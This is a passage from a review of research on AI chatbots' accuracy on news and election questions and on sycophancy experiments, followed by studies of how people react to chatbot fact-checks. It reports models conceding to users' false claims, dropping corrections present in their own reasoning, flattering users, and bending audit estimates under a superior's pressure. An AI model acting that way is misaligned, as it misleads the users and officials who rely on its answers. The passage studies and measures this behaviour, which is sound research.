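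The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran a much broader audit with the BBC, published as *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" The organisers chose the questions that the most broadcasters had published something about, regardless of difficulty.

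Journalists then graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them. They looked at accuracy, sources, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and whether the assistant had wrongly attributed opinions to a broadcaster. A factual error counted as significant if it "could materially mislead the reader".

By this standard 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. The figure rises to 81% with minor problems included. The most common problem was sourcing, which means that an answer gave no source or cited a page that did not support it. The EBU's counts also allow a separate rate for factual errors, leaving out misquotations:

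| Assistant | Any significant problem | Sourcing | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 17% |

Gemini had by far the worst overall score but the fewest significant factual errors. Its sourcing was so poor that excluding Gemini would lower the overall 45% to 34%. Gemini also misquoted people more often than the others did, and when misquotations count as errors, all four assistants have error rates between 18% and 22%. Bad sourcing is a serious fault, but an answer with a useless link may still be correct. The 45% is more than double the rate of significant factual errors, so it does not mean that chatbots get almost half of the news wrong.

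Outdated information was again among the most common mistakes. More than a month after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot each told at least one broadcaster that he was still pope. Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date he died. The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions.

The design makes the results less typical of ordinary use. Each question began with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible", which few people would add and which gave the assistants more chances to credit a broadcaster with something it never said. But the broadcasters also lifted the technical blocks that normally keep AI companies from using many of their articles, which should have helped the assistants. The broadcasters compete with chatbots for audiences and want regulators to act, though grading without the assistants' names gives some protection against bias.

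The BBC had run a smaller version six months earlier, so its own figures give some idea of the trend. The share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, too large a drop to be chance. Significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, but with 362 answers in one round and 237 in the other, that difference could easily be chance. The earlier round also used paid versions of some assistants, so the comparison may understate the improvement.

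ChatGPT's default model had already changed from GPT-4o to GPT-5 by the time the EBU published the report. *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, an account by the German broadcaster DW, which took part, mentions hopes of continuing the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still used the 2025 figures, which are now a year and a half old and describe products that have since changed.

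### Voter guides for every county

Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, several news sites misinterpreted a Washington Post figure and reported that chatbots had made errors in up to 48% of voter guides. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, called this "a nearly 48-percent error rate".

For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), a newspaper asked six chatbots for guides to the races and candidates at addresses in every county in the United States, and analysed more than 3,000 guides. Of these, 48% did not say which congressional district the address was in. Of the guides that did name a district, 22% named the wrong one, so about 41% of all the guides named the right district.

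A voter guide that names no House district is a poor one, since every voter has a House race on the ballot. But the omission may prompt the voter to look elsewhere, while a guide with the wrong district lists candidates the voter can't vote for. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity gave the wrong district least often, but only because they usually named none. Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ gave the wrong district for more than one address in five. Similarly, GPT-4o looked safest on claims in 30 languages because it so often declined to answer.

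Many of the errors came from the web. For an address in Burke County, Georgia, ChatGPT repeated a mistake from a small site that labels much of its content as AI-generated. The site's owner, who described himself to the Post as "just a guy with a laptop," fixed the page. A web search about local elections may find few pages to choose from. OpenAI and Anthropic both had partnerships to supply official voting information, but their chatbots still made significant errors. After the newspaper contacted the companies, Amazon paused Alexa's voter guides and OpenAI appeared to change how ChatGPT responds, so the same test would now give different results.

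In a separate audit for a nonprofit, the Dewey Square Group, a consultancy, asked seven chatbots real voters' questions about how to vote. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the findings from NPR's coverage. In October, 13.9% of the answers were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. The second figure is more useful to an election office than a single overall error rate. Accuracy varied widely between chatbots. Claude was wrong on about one in three voting questions and ChatGPT on about one in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

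### What counts as an error

An audit by Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, shows most clearly how much the definition of a flawed answer matters. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports that an answer about the midterms has a 90% chance of being materially flawed, meaning that it has a factual error, a clear partisan lean or a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet. About 36% of the election answers contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Forum AI marked down roughly another 54% only for their slant or sources.

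| Audit | Questions | What counted as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Fact, trial | Claims spreading online | Major factual error | 39 errors, no rate |
| Full Fact, benchmark | 22 factual and civic questions, daily | Weakness on any of five criteria | Mixed |
| EBU | 30 popular searches about the news | Significant problem of any kind | 45% |
| Schaul and Duncan | Voter guides by address | Wrong congressional district | 22% of guides naming one |
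| Dewey Square Group | Voters' questions about how to vote | Outdated or inaccurate answer | 13.9% |
| Forum AI | Questions about elections | Factual error, partisan lean or state-controlled source | 90% |

The audits also tested different products. The EBU's partners used the free consumer versions, while Full Fact's trial used developer connections. Even a consumer product can change so much during an audit that an average score doesn't accurately describe the version before or after the change. During States United's *AI and Elections*, a study of voters' questions, Google's AI stopped writing summaries for many election queries around 2 February 2026 and returned lists of links instead.

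Most of these audits also lack a comparison with what people would otherwise use. Without one, an error rate doesn't show whether a chatbot is an improvement. A chatbot that is wrong in 14% of cases could be better than an hour of searching, or much worse than a phone call to the election office. NPR and NewsGuard did include a comparison in August 2026, when they put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots were more likely than the search engines to challenge the false story, as Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*. Thirty questions on one subject can't show whether chatbots are better in general.

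### From audit questions to ordinary use

An overall error rate is an average over kinds of question, weighted by how often people ask each kind:

overall error rate = sum over all kinds of question of (share of questions × error rate for that kind)

The mix of easy and hard questions that auditors choose can change the result more than the choice of chatbot does. In the EBU's audit, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake. Someone who asked the same four assistants nine questions like the first for every one like the second would meet such problems in about 13% of answers, or 43% if the proportions were reversed.

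Auditors have good reasons to prefer hard questions, but these can differ from what the public usually asks. NewsGuard (2025) bases its questions on known falsehoods. It found that ten leading chatbots repeated them 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. This is a useful measure of how well chatbots resist propaganda, but most people rarely ask about that. Full Fact's trial started from claims that its reporters had already thought worth checking. The EBU came closer to ordinary use by starting from popular searches, though it covered only news.

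Chatbots could also perform worse in ordinary use than audits suggest, because users' questions are often less tidy than an auditor's and many concern local matters about which there is little information on the web. The number of people affected is hard to estimate. Schaul and Duncan cite a survey in which two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information, while Wilkins cites a Pew Research Center survey in which only 8% of voters had asked a chatbot about the midterms.

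A ministry can't learn from any of these audits how often its own chatbot is wrong. To find out, it would have to draw a random sample of the questions citizens sent, have specialists grade the answers, and repeat this whenever the supplier changes the model.

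## Experiments on whether models give way to the user

Most audits record only a chatbot's first answer, but users often argue with that answer or include their own opinion in the question. Researchers test how this affects the verdict by keeping the question the same and changing only what the user says about it. If a model answers correctly when the user asks neutrally, but usually agrees with a user who states a wrong answer, the user's statement is very likely the cause.

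### How training can reward agreement

Sycophancy is usually explained as a result of training models on human preferences. Developers show raters two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. The developers then train a separate program, the reward model, to predict these choices and give any answer a score. Finally, they train the language model to write answers that score highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, the reward model learns to give those answers high scores, which trains the language model to agree with users.

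Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that matching the user's beliefs made an answer roughly 6% more likely to win in about 15,000 comparisons, according to *PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025). The best-known case of sycophancy in a product came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users. OpenAI said training had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

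Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the mathematics. In the simplest case, a model can either agree with a user's false belief or correct it, and every answer of the same kind gets the same score. Training then changes the odds of agreement as follows:

odds after training = odds before training × exp(reward margin / β)

The reward margin is the score for agreeing minus the score for correcting. β (beta) controls how closely training keeps the model to its earlier behaviour, so a small β lets the reward change the model a lot. Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of this quantity. Suppose the model agreed 20% of the time before training, which is odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. A margin equal to β multiplies the odds by about 2.72, to 0.68, or a 40% chance of agreeing. A margin of 3β raises the chance to 83%.

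By the same formula, training does little harm when the model was already unlikely to agree. If the reward favours agreement by one β, a 1% chance of agreeing rises to 2.7%. If the reward favours correction by the same amount, a 20% chance of agreeing falls to 8%, so RLHF doesn't make models more sycophantic on every question.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement, using factual questions on which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first one. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and publicly available reward models scored them. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then generated several ordinary answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more candidates produced more agreement on prompts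 where the reward favoured it, and less on the others. This supports the proposed mechanism, although the reward models inside commercial products may be better or worse than the public ones.

Shapira and colleagues also suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, because someone with a false belief will tend to prefer an answer that confirms it. They did not test this. If they are right, thumbs-up ratings from users are a particularly poor guide to factual accuracy.

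### What models concede

Experiments show that finished models give way far more on some questions than on others. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, tested eight models from eight developers, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning switched off. In each four-turn conversation, the user asked one of 200 questions neutrally, then pushed a particular answer three times, more directly each time. If the question had a correct answer, the user pushed a wrong one.

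The pressure came in 13 forms. One repeated the claim, eight added a bad argument, such as an appeal to authority or to what everyone believes, and four added emotion, such as despair. Two other language models labelled the replies. Three human annotators checked 120 labels on which those two models agreed, and at least two of the annotators gave the same label in 118 cases. A conversation counted as a concession if the model's last reply adopted the answer being pushed. Yang and colleagues excluded conversations in which the model had given that answer before any pressure.

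| What the user pushed | Share of conversations in which the model conceded |
|---|---|
| A wrong answer about a well-established fact | 1.3% |
| A wrong answer to a puzzle that one clue refutes | 6.4% |
| A wrong answer to a puzzle that takes 4 to 16 clues to refute | 29.7% |
| An exact figure for something nobody has measured | 8.0% |
| One side of a contested policy question | 13.1% |
| A personal choice | 77.0% |

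A user's choice about their own life has no correct answer for the model to abandon, so the 77.0% is not an error rate. An average over all six rows would be of very little use to a fact-checker.

The type of question predicted concessions much better than the choice of model did, and the form of pressure made little difference. Plain repetition produced concessions in 15.0% of conversations, bad arguments in 12.9% and emotional appeals in 13.2%. Of the final concessions, 84% first appeared immediately after the first push.

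Models differed most on claims they could not check. Gemini 3 Flash asserted the user's figure for an unmeasured quantity in 35.6% of conversations, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.5 never did. On contested policies, the rate ranged from 0.4% for Grok 4.3 to 51.4% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. If a citizen insists on an exact number of undetected tax frauds, one model might therefore confirm it and another refuse to.

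Yang and colleagues used the puzzles to measure verification cost. Each puzzle listed clues about several people, their houses, pets and so on. If the question was which pet the Dane owned and the user insisted on the dog, the verification cost was the smallest number of clues that together ruled out the dog, as calculated by a solver program. The researchers asked two questions about each puzzle. A single clue refuted the user's answer to the first, while refuting the user's answer to the second took between four and 16 clues. All eight models conceded more often on the second question, by 7 to 43 percentage points. The overall concession rate was 48.0% when refutation took 12 or 16 clues.

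GLM-5.2 conceded in 13% of conversations when the puzzle had four clues and in 67% when it had eight. Claude Sonnet 5 almost never conceded on puzzles with up to eight clues, but did so in about 30% of conversations at twelve. When models did not concede on the easier puzzles, they often quoted the clue that contradicted the user, which suggests that they resisted because they had checked the clues.

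### Giving in and not knowing

A model may concede because it never knew the answer, since questions that are hard to check are usually hard to answer as well. Yang and colleagues used the model's first answers to the same puzzle in the other twelve conversations to judge whether it could solve the puzzle. If at least 80% were right, they classed the puzzle as one the model could solve and called conceding on it a flip. If at most 20% were right, they classed it as one the model could not solve and called conceding on it deference.

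On the deep puzzles, models flipped in 11 of 310 conversations (3.5%) and deferred in 114 of 321 (35.5%), so most concessions came from models that had no reliable answer to give up. Deference often replaces one wrong answer with another, so it may barely change a model's accuracy score. It can still do harm by making a user's false belief seem independently confirmed, so the model should have abstained instead.

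Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, also found that models give way more often when they are uncertain, but that uncertainty does not explain every switch. They asked seven models the same multiple-choice questions 50 or 100 times each and treated a model as certain if its answer never changed. They then suggested a new wrong option and asked the model whether it would switch. On economics questions, the models switched 10.1% of the time when certain and 37.6% when uncertain. On medical diagnosis questions, the figures were 29.0% and 39.6%, so models often abandoned answers they had given every time.

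For GPT-5.4, the only commercial model in the study, uncertainty made a large difference in economics (5.5% against 21.9%) and almost none in diagnosis (16.6% against 18.1%). But a model can give the same wrong answer a hundred times, so certainty in this sense doesn't show that the answer was correct. Yang and colleagues' flips are a better measure of a model giving up a correct answer.

### Users compared with other sources

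A model needs to be able to change its answer when the user correctly disagrees. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that factual sycophancy is a by-product of the useful ability to take account of new information in the conversation. If so, a false claim should shift a model's answer whoever makes it, and shift it more when the source looks reliable.

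They tested this by giving difficult multiple-choice exam questions to two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) and two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5). For each question that a model had answered correctly, they added a claim in favour of the most plausible wrong option, which another language model had picked. They varied who made the claim.

Experts, textbooks and other credible-looking sources changed the models' answers far more often than users did. A user had slightly more influence than a neutral third party. The models followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better track record. When a user and a credible source each backed a different wrong answer, models that changed their answers usually switched to the source's.

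Shapira and colleagues also tested whether models agree in order to please the person reading. The prompt said either that the user would see the answer and could respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's false belief had about the same effect in both conditions. This is evidence against models adjusting their answers to the audience at that moment. It doesn't rule out the usual explanation, that models learn to agree from raters during training, because that habit could persist when no user is watching.

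In a further test, half the questions were ones that a model had first answered wrongly, and on these the suggestion was correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of users' suggestions and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78%. Opus's lower rate does not by itself show that it did better, because it adopted only 27% of suggestions from a credible source, while Sonnet adopted 98%.

The rates combine good and bad changes, so they only set limits on each. If correct and wrong suggestions count equally, Sonnet must have adopted at least 56% of users' wrong suggestions, even if it accepted every correct one. On the same assumption, Opus must have rejected at least 46% of the correct answers from credible sources, even if it never accepted a wrong one. The better model for fact-checking depends on how often its users and sources are right.

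In two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, Shapira and colleagues set to zero the 1,000 internal numbers, out of billions, that contributed most to sycophantic answers. The models gave way to users less and kept most of their general abilities, but they also accepted fewer correct answers from credible sources. This suggests that sycophancy and useful updating depend on some of the same internal numbers, at least in small models that are now old.

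### Arguments that go on for 25 turns

The experiments so far involved at most three pushes. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, let a simulated user argue for up to 25 turns. Claude Sonnet 5 played someone who sincerely believed a falsehood, never gave it up and had to find a new argument each time. The conversations began with 100 questions that took something false for granted. One assumed that traffic lights use weight sensors in the road to detect cars. (They generally detect metal electromagnetically.)

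| Model | Did not correct the false premise at first | Gave way within 5 turns | Gave way within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 51% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | 50% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 42% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2% | 25% | 65% |

The last two columns include the questions on which a model's first reply did not state the correct position, but leaving those out barely changes the results. GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, first stated the correct position on 98 questions and gave way on 63 of them.

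These rates are high partly because the test counted a model as giving way the first time it asserted the falsehood in its own voice, and then ended, so the model had no chance to recover. A model with a 4% chance of giving way after each of 24 pushes would do so at least once in about 62% of conversations. Sonnet 5 also judged the replies, and a human annotator agreed with its verdicts on 86% of a sample from these conversations.

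DeepSeek V4 Pro gave way much more often when the simulated user could adapt, in 50% of conversations within five turns compared with 20% against fixed scripts. This may explain why models in Yang and colleagues' experiment rarely gave way after resisting the first push. The user in that experiment kept making the same claim, while Tang and colleagues' user answered the model's objections.

Tang and colleagues also found that the model's position weakened after 44.3% of emotional appeals, compared with 21.6% of plain disagreements. This seems to contradict Yang and colleagues, who found no extra effect of emotion. But the simulated user in Tang's study chose its tactics as it went along, and may have turned to emotion when the model's position was already weakening. Yang and colleagues fixed the form of pressure in advance, so their result is better evidence about cause and effect, at least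 for short scripted appeals.

Some models produce a readable record of their reasoning before they answer. In 50% to 83% of the collapses that Tang and colleagues could examine on these questions, the record still contained the correct position. DeepSeek's reasoning about the traffic lights described agreeing as a lie and included a planned correction, but its reply left the correction out. Such records are an imperfect guide to why a model gives an answer, but these cases look more like flips than deference. A model may defer mainly because it does not know the answer, as in the puzzles, but also give up facts it knows if a user argues long enough.

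### One model, several rates

All three experiments tested Claude Sonnet 5, so its results illustrate how much the outcome depends on the test.

| Experiment | Situation | Share in which Claude Sonnet 5 gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Well-established facts, three pushes | Under 4% |
| Yang and colleagues | Deep puzzles, reasoning off | 19.2% |
| Tang and colleagues | False premises, up to 5 turns | 42% |
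| Tang and colleagues | False premises, up to 25 turns | 74% |
| Shapira, Cheng and Orgad | Exam questions, right and wrong suggestions | 78% |

The 78% includes cases in which changing the answer was correct, while Yang and colleagues counted only changes to a wrong answer on questions that had a right one. The model had also got half the exam questions wrong at first, and deference is most likely on such questions. The exam's wrong options were deliberately plausible, and ruling one out could require expert knowledge, whereas a model could check the facts in Yang and colleagues' test in a single step.

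In an earlier experiment, Celebi and colleagues added a false claim from a supposed expert to 1,302 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 followed the expert 80% of the time and GPT-5 only 4%, which suggests that newer models resist simple pressure much better. However, the wrong option was randomly chosen and fixed, and it was often easy to reject, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5 would resist a plausible falsehood.

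Other tests use the term "sycophancy" for different behavior. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and found that the term covered behavior ranging from accepting factual errors to praising the user's character. Gemini was the most sycophantic model on a benchmark of factual rebuttals and the least sycophantic on one about personal advice. A ministry that chose a model by its score on the personal advice benchmark could therefore end up with the one most prone to give way on facts.

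### Everyday questions and friendly models

In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used questions closer to those the public asks. They put 12,165 yes-or-no questions from real Chinese web searches to versions of Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao. The models answered from memory with "Yes", "No" or "Uncertain". In one version of the prompt, the user added, "I think the answer is Yes. What do you think?" or the same with "No".

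With a neutral prompt, the models answered 44% to 63% of the questions correctly. When the user stated a wrong belief, the share of wrong answers rose in every set-up, by between 1 and 12 percentage points. Accuracy fell by at most 5.2 points, because many of the new errors replaced answers of "Uncertain". With reasoning on, Doubao's wrong answers rose from 21% to 31% and its abstentions fell from 16% to 6%, but its accuracy stayed at 63%, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the effect.

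Training models to sound warm can also make the problem worse. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found that such training made models more likely to endorse users' false beliefs, particularly when the users expressed emotion, as Tang and colleagues report. A public body might want its chatbot to sound friendly to anxious citizens, but the chatbot would then be most likely to confirm those citizens' mistakes.

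### When the person objecting is a superior

Inside an institution, the person who disagrees with a model may be a senior official. Wang (2026), in *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment*, tested nine models, including GPT-6 and Claude 5.5, in a comparable accounting situation. Each model worked for a senior associate on an audit and estimated how much a company should set aside for costs such as warranty claims. The documents supported one figure. Someone then called the estimate too high or too low without giving evidence.

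When the company's finance chief asked for a lower figure, which would have made profits look better, the models lowered their estimates in only 2 of 371 trials, neither involving GPT-6 or Claude. The auditor's own superior had more influence. When the superior asked for a higher, more cautious figure, the GPT-6 and Claude models raised theirs in 25% of trials, compared with 4% when someone merely asked them to confirm it. The rate after the superior's request was 2% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 50% for Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model from the same developer.

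Two of the three open models did much worse. Gemma 4 31B lowered its estimate for the superior in all 38 trials and Qwen3.8 27B in 43 of 48, although both had all the evidence. Public bodies may prefer to run models like these on their own computers for confidentiality, but would need to test them first. The pressure in this experiment was mild, and a senior official who controls the system prompt could apply much more.

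### Leading questions, invented citations and costly claims

A user can assume a falsehood in a question without arguing for it, as in "Why did Congress give itself a 21% raise in 2022?" The four commercial models that Tang and colleagues tested failed to correct such premises in only 2% to 8% of first replies, so current models usually correct familiar misconceptions. Liu and colleagues' results suggest caution about less familiar ones, where a user's stated belief can lead a model to give a wrong verdict when it would otherwise have abstained.

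A user who suggests a specific answer ("Wasn't it 21%?") influences a model's verdict more than one who only expresses doubt ("Are you sure?"). In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) tested mostly small open models and found that they almost never corrected an error when the user simply asked again or said that the answer was wrong. Supplying the correct answer fixed many errors, but supplying a plausible wrong one also turned many correct answers into errors.

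An invented citation is probably a bigger danger than an insistent user. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found that models were especially likely to follow a claim that appeared to be the official result of a lookup tool. When the user only reported that the tool had returned that answer, most models shifted toward the claim nearly as much. Someone who writes that the Congressional Research Service has confirmed the 21% raise could therefore give the claim the authority of a source that contradicts it. The user may be lying or may have copied the citation in good faith from a post. A model with web search could look for the report, but these experiments did not let the models search, so they can't show how often a chatbot that can would accept the false citation.

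Claims that are hard to verify expose several of a model's weaknesses at once. To check a claim about how much of the 2022 spending bill goes to congressional staff, a model might have to find several amounts and add them up without counting any twice. If it can't, it may have no answer of its own to defend when the user insists on a figure. The puzzle results suggest that this risk rises steeply once a check needs many steps, although the exact rates apply only to the puzzles.

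Someone else who reads such an exchange may see only the model's final verdict. To judge whether the model reached it independently, they would need to know whether the user had suggested the answer first and how many times the model had rejected it.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is not to tell the model what the user believes. Yang and colleagues recommend asking neutrally, but did not compare neutral and leading versions of the same first question. Liu and colleagues did, and they also tried telling the models not to go along with the user unless the claim was true. These are their results with reasoning on:

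| What the prompt contained | Qwen, right / wrong | DeepSeek, right / wrong | Doubao, right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 61.3% / 29.3% | 56.7% / 19.9% | 62.8% / 21.1% |
| User's wrong belief | 56.1% / 41.4% | 54.8% / 26.9% | 63.0% / 31.1% |
| User's wrong belief and warning | 63.3% / 33.5% | 51.6% / 22.8% | 58.5% / 31.5% |
| User's correct belief | 71.0% / 25.7% | 63.9% / 18.5% | 73.1% / 21.8% |
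| User's correct belief and warning | 64.4% / 31.3% | 57.2% / 17.4% | 69.5% / 20.1% |

Neutral wording removed the influence of users' wrong beliefs, but also that of their correct ones, which had raised accuracy by 7 to 10 points. If users were right half the time, hiding their beliefs would reduce wrong answers by about 3 to 5 points and right answers by about 2 to 5, and those answers would become "Uncertain" instead. This is probably worthwhile for a public body that can pass uncertain cases to a person.

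The warning worked less well. On the same assumption, it would reduce wrong answers by only one to three points, while leaving Qwen's accuracy almost unchanged and cutting DeepSeek's and Doubao's by four to five points. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found a similar problem in other models, where instructions that warned only about the user's influence also made the models less willing to accept answers from credible sources.

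An operator can hide the asker's view automatically by having one program rewrite the message before another checks it, as Lenz did when it turned an angry post about Canadian Christians into a calm proposition. Hiding the answer from the user, as in the test with the independent grader, is a different measure and had little effect. The rewriting program has to keep any evidence the user supplies, such as a link to a new law, because the model may need it. It should pass on the link as something to check and leave out the user's confidence in it. Rewriting also can't remove every hint, since "Did members' pay rise by 21%?" still contains a candidate answer, unlike "How did members' pay change in 2022?"

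More reasoning helps models resist pressure when they have everything they need to reach the answer. Yang and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna again at maximum reasoning effort, and concessions on the deep puzzles fell to zero, from 19.2% for Sonnet and 12.5% for Luna. Luna had solved 24.4% of these puzzles before any pressure and now solved 98.1%. Sonnet's improvement is less certain because many of its replies to the hardest items ran past the length limit and are missing. In the conversations available at both effort settings, its concessions fell by 7.8 points. Such long replies would also be slow and expensive for a public service.

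Reasoning can make a model more likely to give way to the user when it lacks the facts. In Liu and colleagues' test, all three models were more likely to change an "Uncertain" to the user's wrong answer with reasoning on than with it off. With reasoning on, Qwen did so in 56.1% of the cases where it was first uncertain. The puzzles contained all the necessary clues, while the search questions depended on what the models remembered. Retrieval could make fact-checking more like the puzzles by giving the model the evidence, so reasoning and retrieval probably work best together.

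However, the retrieved text has to contain the answer. Tran added one retrieved sentence to questions that a model persistently got wrong. Sentences that contained the answer corrected 67% to 76% of the errors, while sentences that did not corrected at most 12%. Sentences without the answer also turned many correct answers into wrong ones, up to 70% of them in one case.

Asking again is a much weaker safeguard. Tran tracked 81 wrong answers that Qwen2.5 7B still gave after the question was repeated once. Repeating the question further corrected two of them, and asking in a fresh chat corrected none. When Tran let the model abstain, it did so for 94% of these errors, but also for 62% of the answers it had right. A fresh chat may still help after a long argument, because it removes the user's earlier pressure, but Tran did not test this.

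Developers could also change the training by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a model agrees with a false belief, as Shapira and colleagues propose in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. In the simple case with two kinds of answer, the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement equals the reward margin. Developers would need a reliable way to detect both agreement and falsehood during training, and the researchers have not yet tried the penalty on a full model.

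Operators should test any remedy with users who are right as well as users who are wrong. Users could push a false claim in half the test conversations and offer a correct one with a real document in the other half, with each half scored separately. A system that refuses every correction would score perfectly on the first half but fail the second, for instance by repeating last year's benefit rate to a citizen who has just supplied the new one.

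## How people respond to a model's verdict

The harm a wrong verdict does depends on how people react to it. A reader may believe it, ignore it or look for a second source, and an official may act on it. Researchers study these reactions by showing people a model's answers and comparing their judgements with those of people who saw no answer, or with their own earlier judgements.

### An early warning from ChatGPT

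The first strong warning came from an experiment with ChatGPT 3.5, a long-outdated model that had no web search. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023; final version in PNAS, 2024), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed 40 real political headlines to 2,159 Americans. Half the headlines were true, and equal numbers favoured each party. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and the others said whether they would share it. Participants in both groups saw the headlines alone, with ChatGPT's verdict underneath, with a button that revealed the verdict, or with a fact-check written by a person.

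ChatGPT recognised false headlines well but seldom confirmed true ones:

| Headlines | Judged true | Unsure | Judged false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false | 0 | 2 | 18 |

The main measure was discernment, the share of true headlines a person believes minus the share of false ones. Someone who believes 60% of the true headlines and 30% of the false ones has a discernment of 30 points. Discernment was 4.5 points lower among people who had to see ChatGPT's verdicts than among people who saw only headlines, though this difference could be due to chance. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points.

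ChatGPT's verdicts lowered belief by 13 points in the four true headlines it judged false, and raised belief by 9 points in the two false headlines it was unsure about. When unsure, ChatGPT often began by saying that the claim was possible, which readers may have taken as mild support. Two headlines are too few to show how people generally read an unsure verdict, but the result casts doubt on the idea that abstaining is the safe choice.

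The comparison with human fact-checks is less fair than it looks. Those fact-checks gave a clear and correct verdict on every headline and said whether the publisher was trustworthy, while ChatGPT was right about only 21 of the 40. The researchers also added the human fact-checks a year later, at the request of reviewers. Most of the 18-point gain came from greater belief in true headlines, and ChatGPT had confirmed only three of those. The experiment therefore shows that clear, correct fact-checks work better than vague and often wrong ones, but not that people trust human fact-checkers more than machines.

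When participants had to click a button to see ChatGPT's verdict on a headline, slightly more than half opened nearly all the verdicts, an average of 37 out of 40. The rest opened only seven or eight. People who opened the verdict on a false headline were more likely to believe the headline than people who didn't, even when ChatGPT had correctly judged it false. For true headlines that ChatGPT had judged false, belief was about 17 points lower among those who opened the verdict. People chose which verdicts to open, so neither difference proves that the verdicts changed anyone's mind. DeVerna and colleagues suggest that many had already made up their minds and were looking for confirmation.

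### A more accurate chatbot with political leanings

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, tested a far more capable system in two experiments with 705 Americans. They built two chatbots on GPT-5.1 with live web search. One was instructed to reflect left-wing principles and searched only left-leaning news sites, while the other was instructed to reflect right-wing principles and searched only right-leaning ones. Both had to begin their answers with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable" and cite fact-checkers such as Snopes where possible. The chatbots labelled between 80% and 91% of headlines correctly.

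Each participant rated their trust in eight recent headlines on a scale of 1 to 5, discussed them with a chatbot and rated them again. In the first experiment, participants discussed four headlines with each of two chatbots. In the second, they chose one of the two.

| Headline and verdict | Average change in trust, first experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, judged true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
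| True headline, judged false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, judged false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, judged true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

The chatbot's politics had little effect on how much people trusted headlines. In the first experiment, trust in true headlines rose somewhat less when both the chatbot and the headline were far from the participant's own views. For false headlines, the chatbot's politics had no detectable effect. When people could choose a chatbot, however, 89% of liberals chose the left-leaning one and 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. He and colleagues note similar early findings on X, where Republicans tend to ask Grok.

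A wrong verdict on a true headline moved trust about as far as a right one, so the average benefit depends heavily on accuracy:

average change = share right × change when right + share wrong × change when wrong

Based on the first experiment's figures, a chatbot that is right about 90% of true headlines and wrong about 10% would raise average trust in them by 0.74 points, while one that is right only half the time would barely change it. This effect of accuracy probably explains much of the contrast with the ChatGPT experiment, in which the chatbot gave three right verdicts and four wrong ones on true headlines. If those readers had reacted as strongly, the effects of these verdicts would have roughly cancelled out. He and colleagues also suggest that the contrast may reflect their use of more recent headlines and a live conversation, whereas the earlier participants saw only a fixed text.

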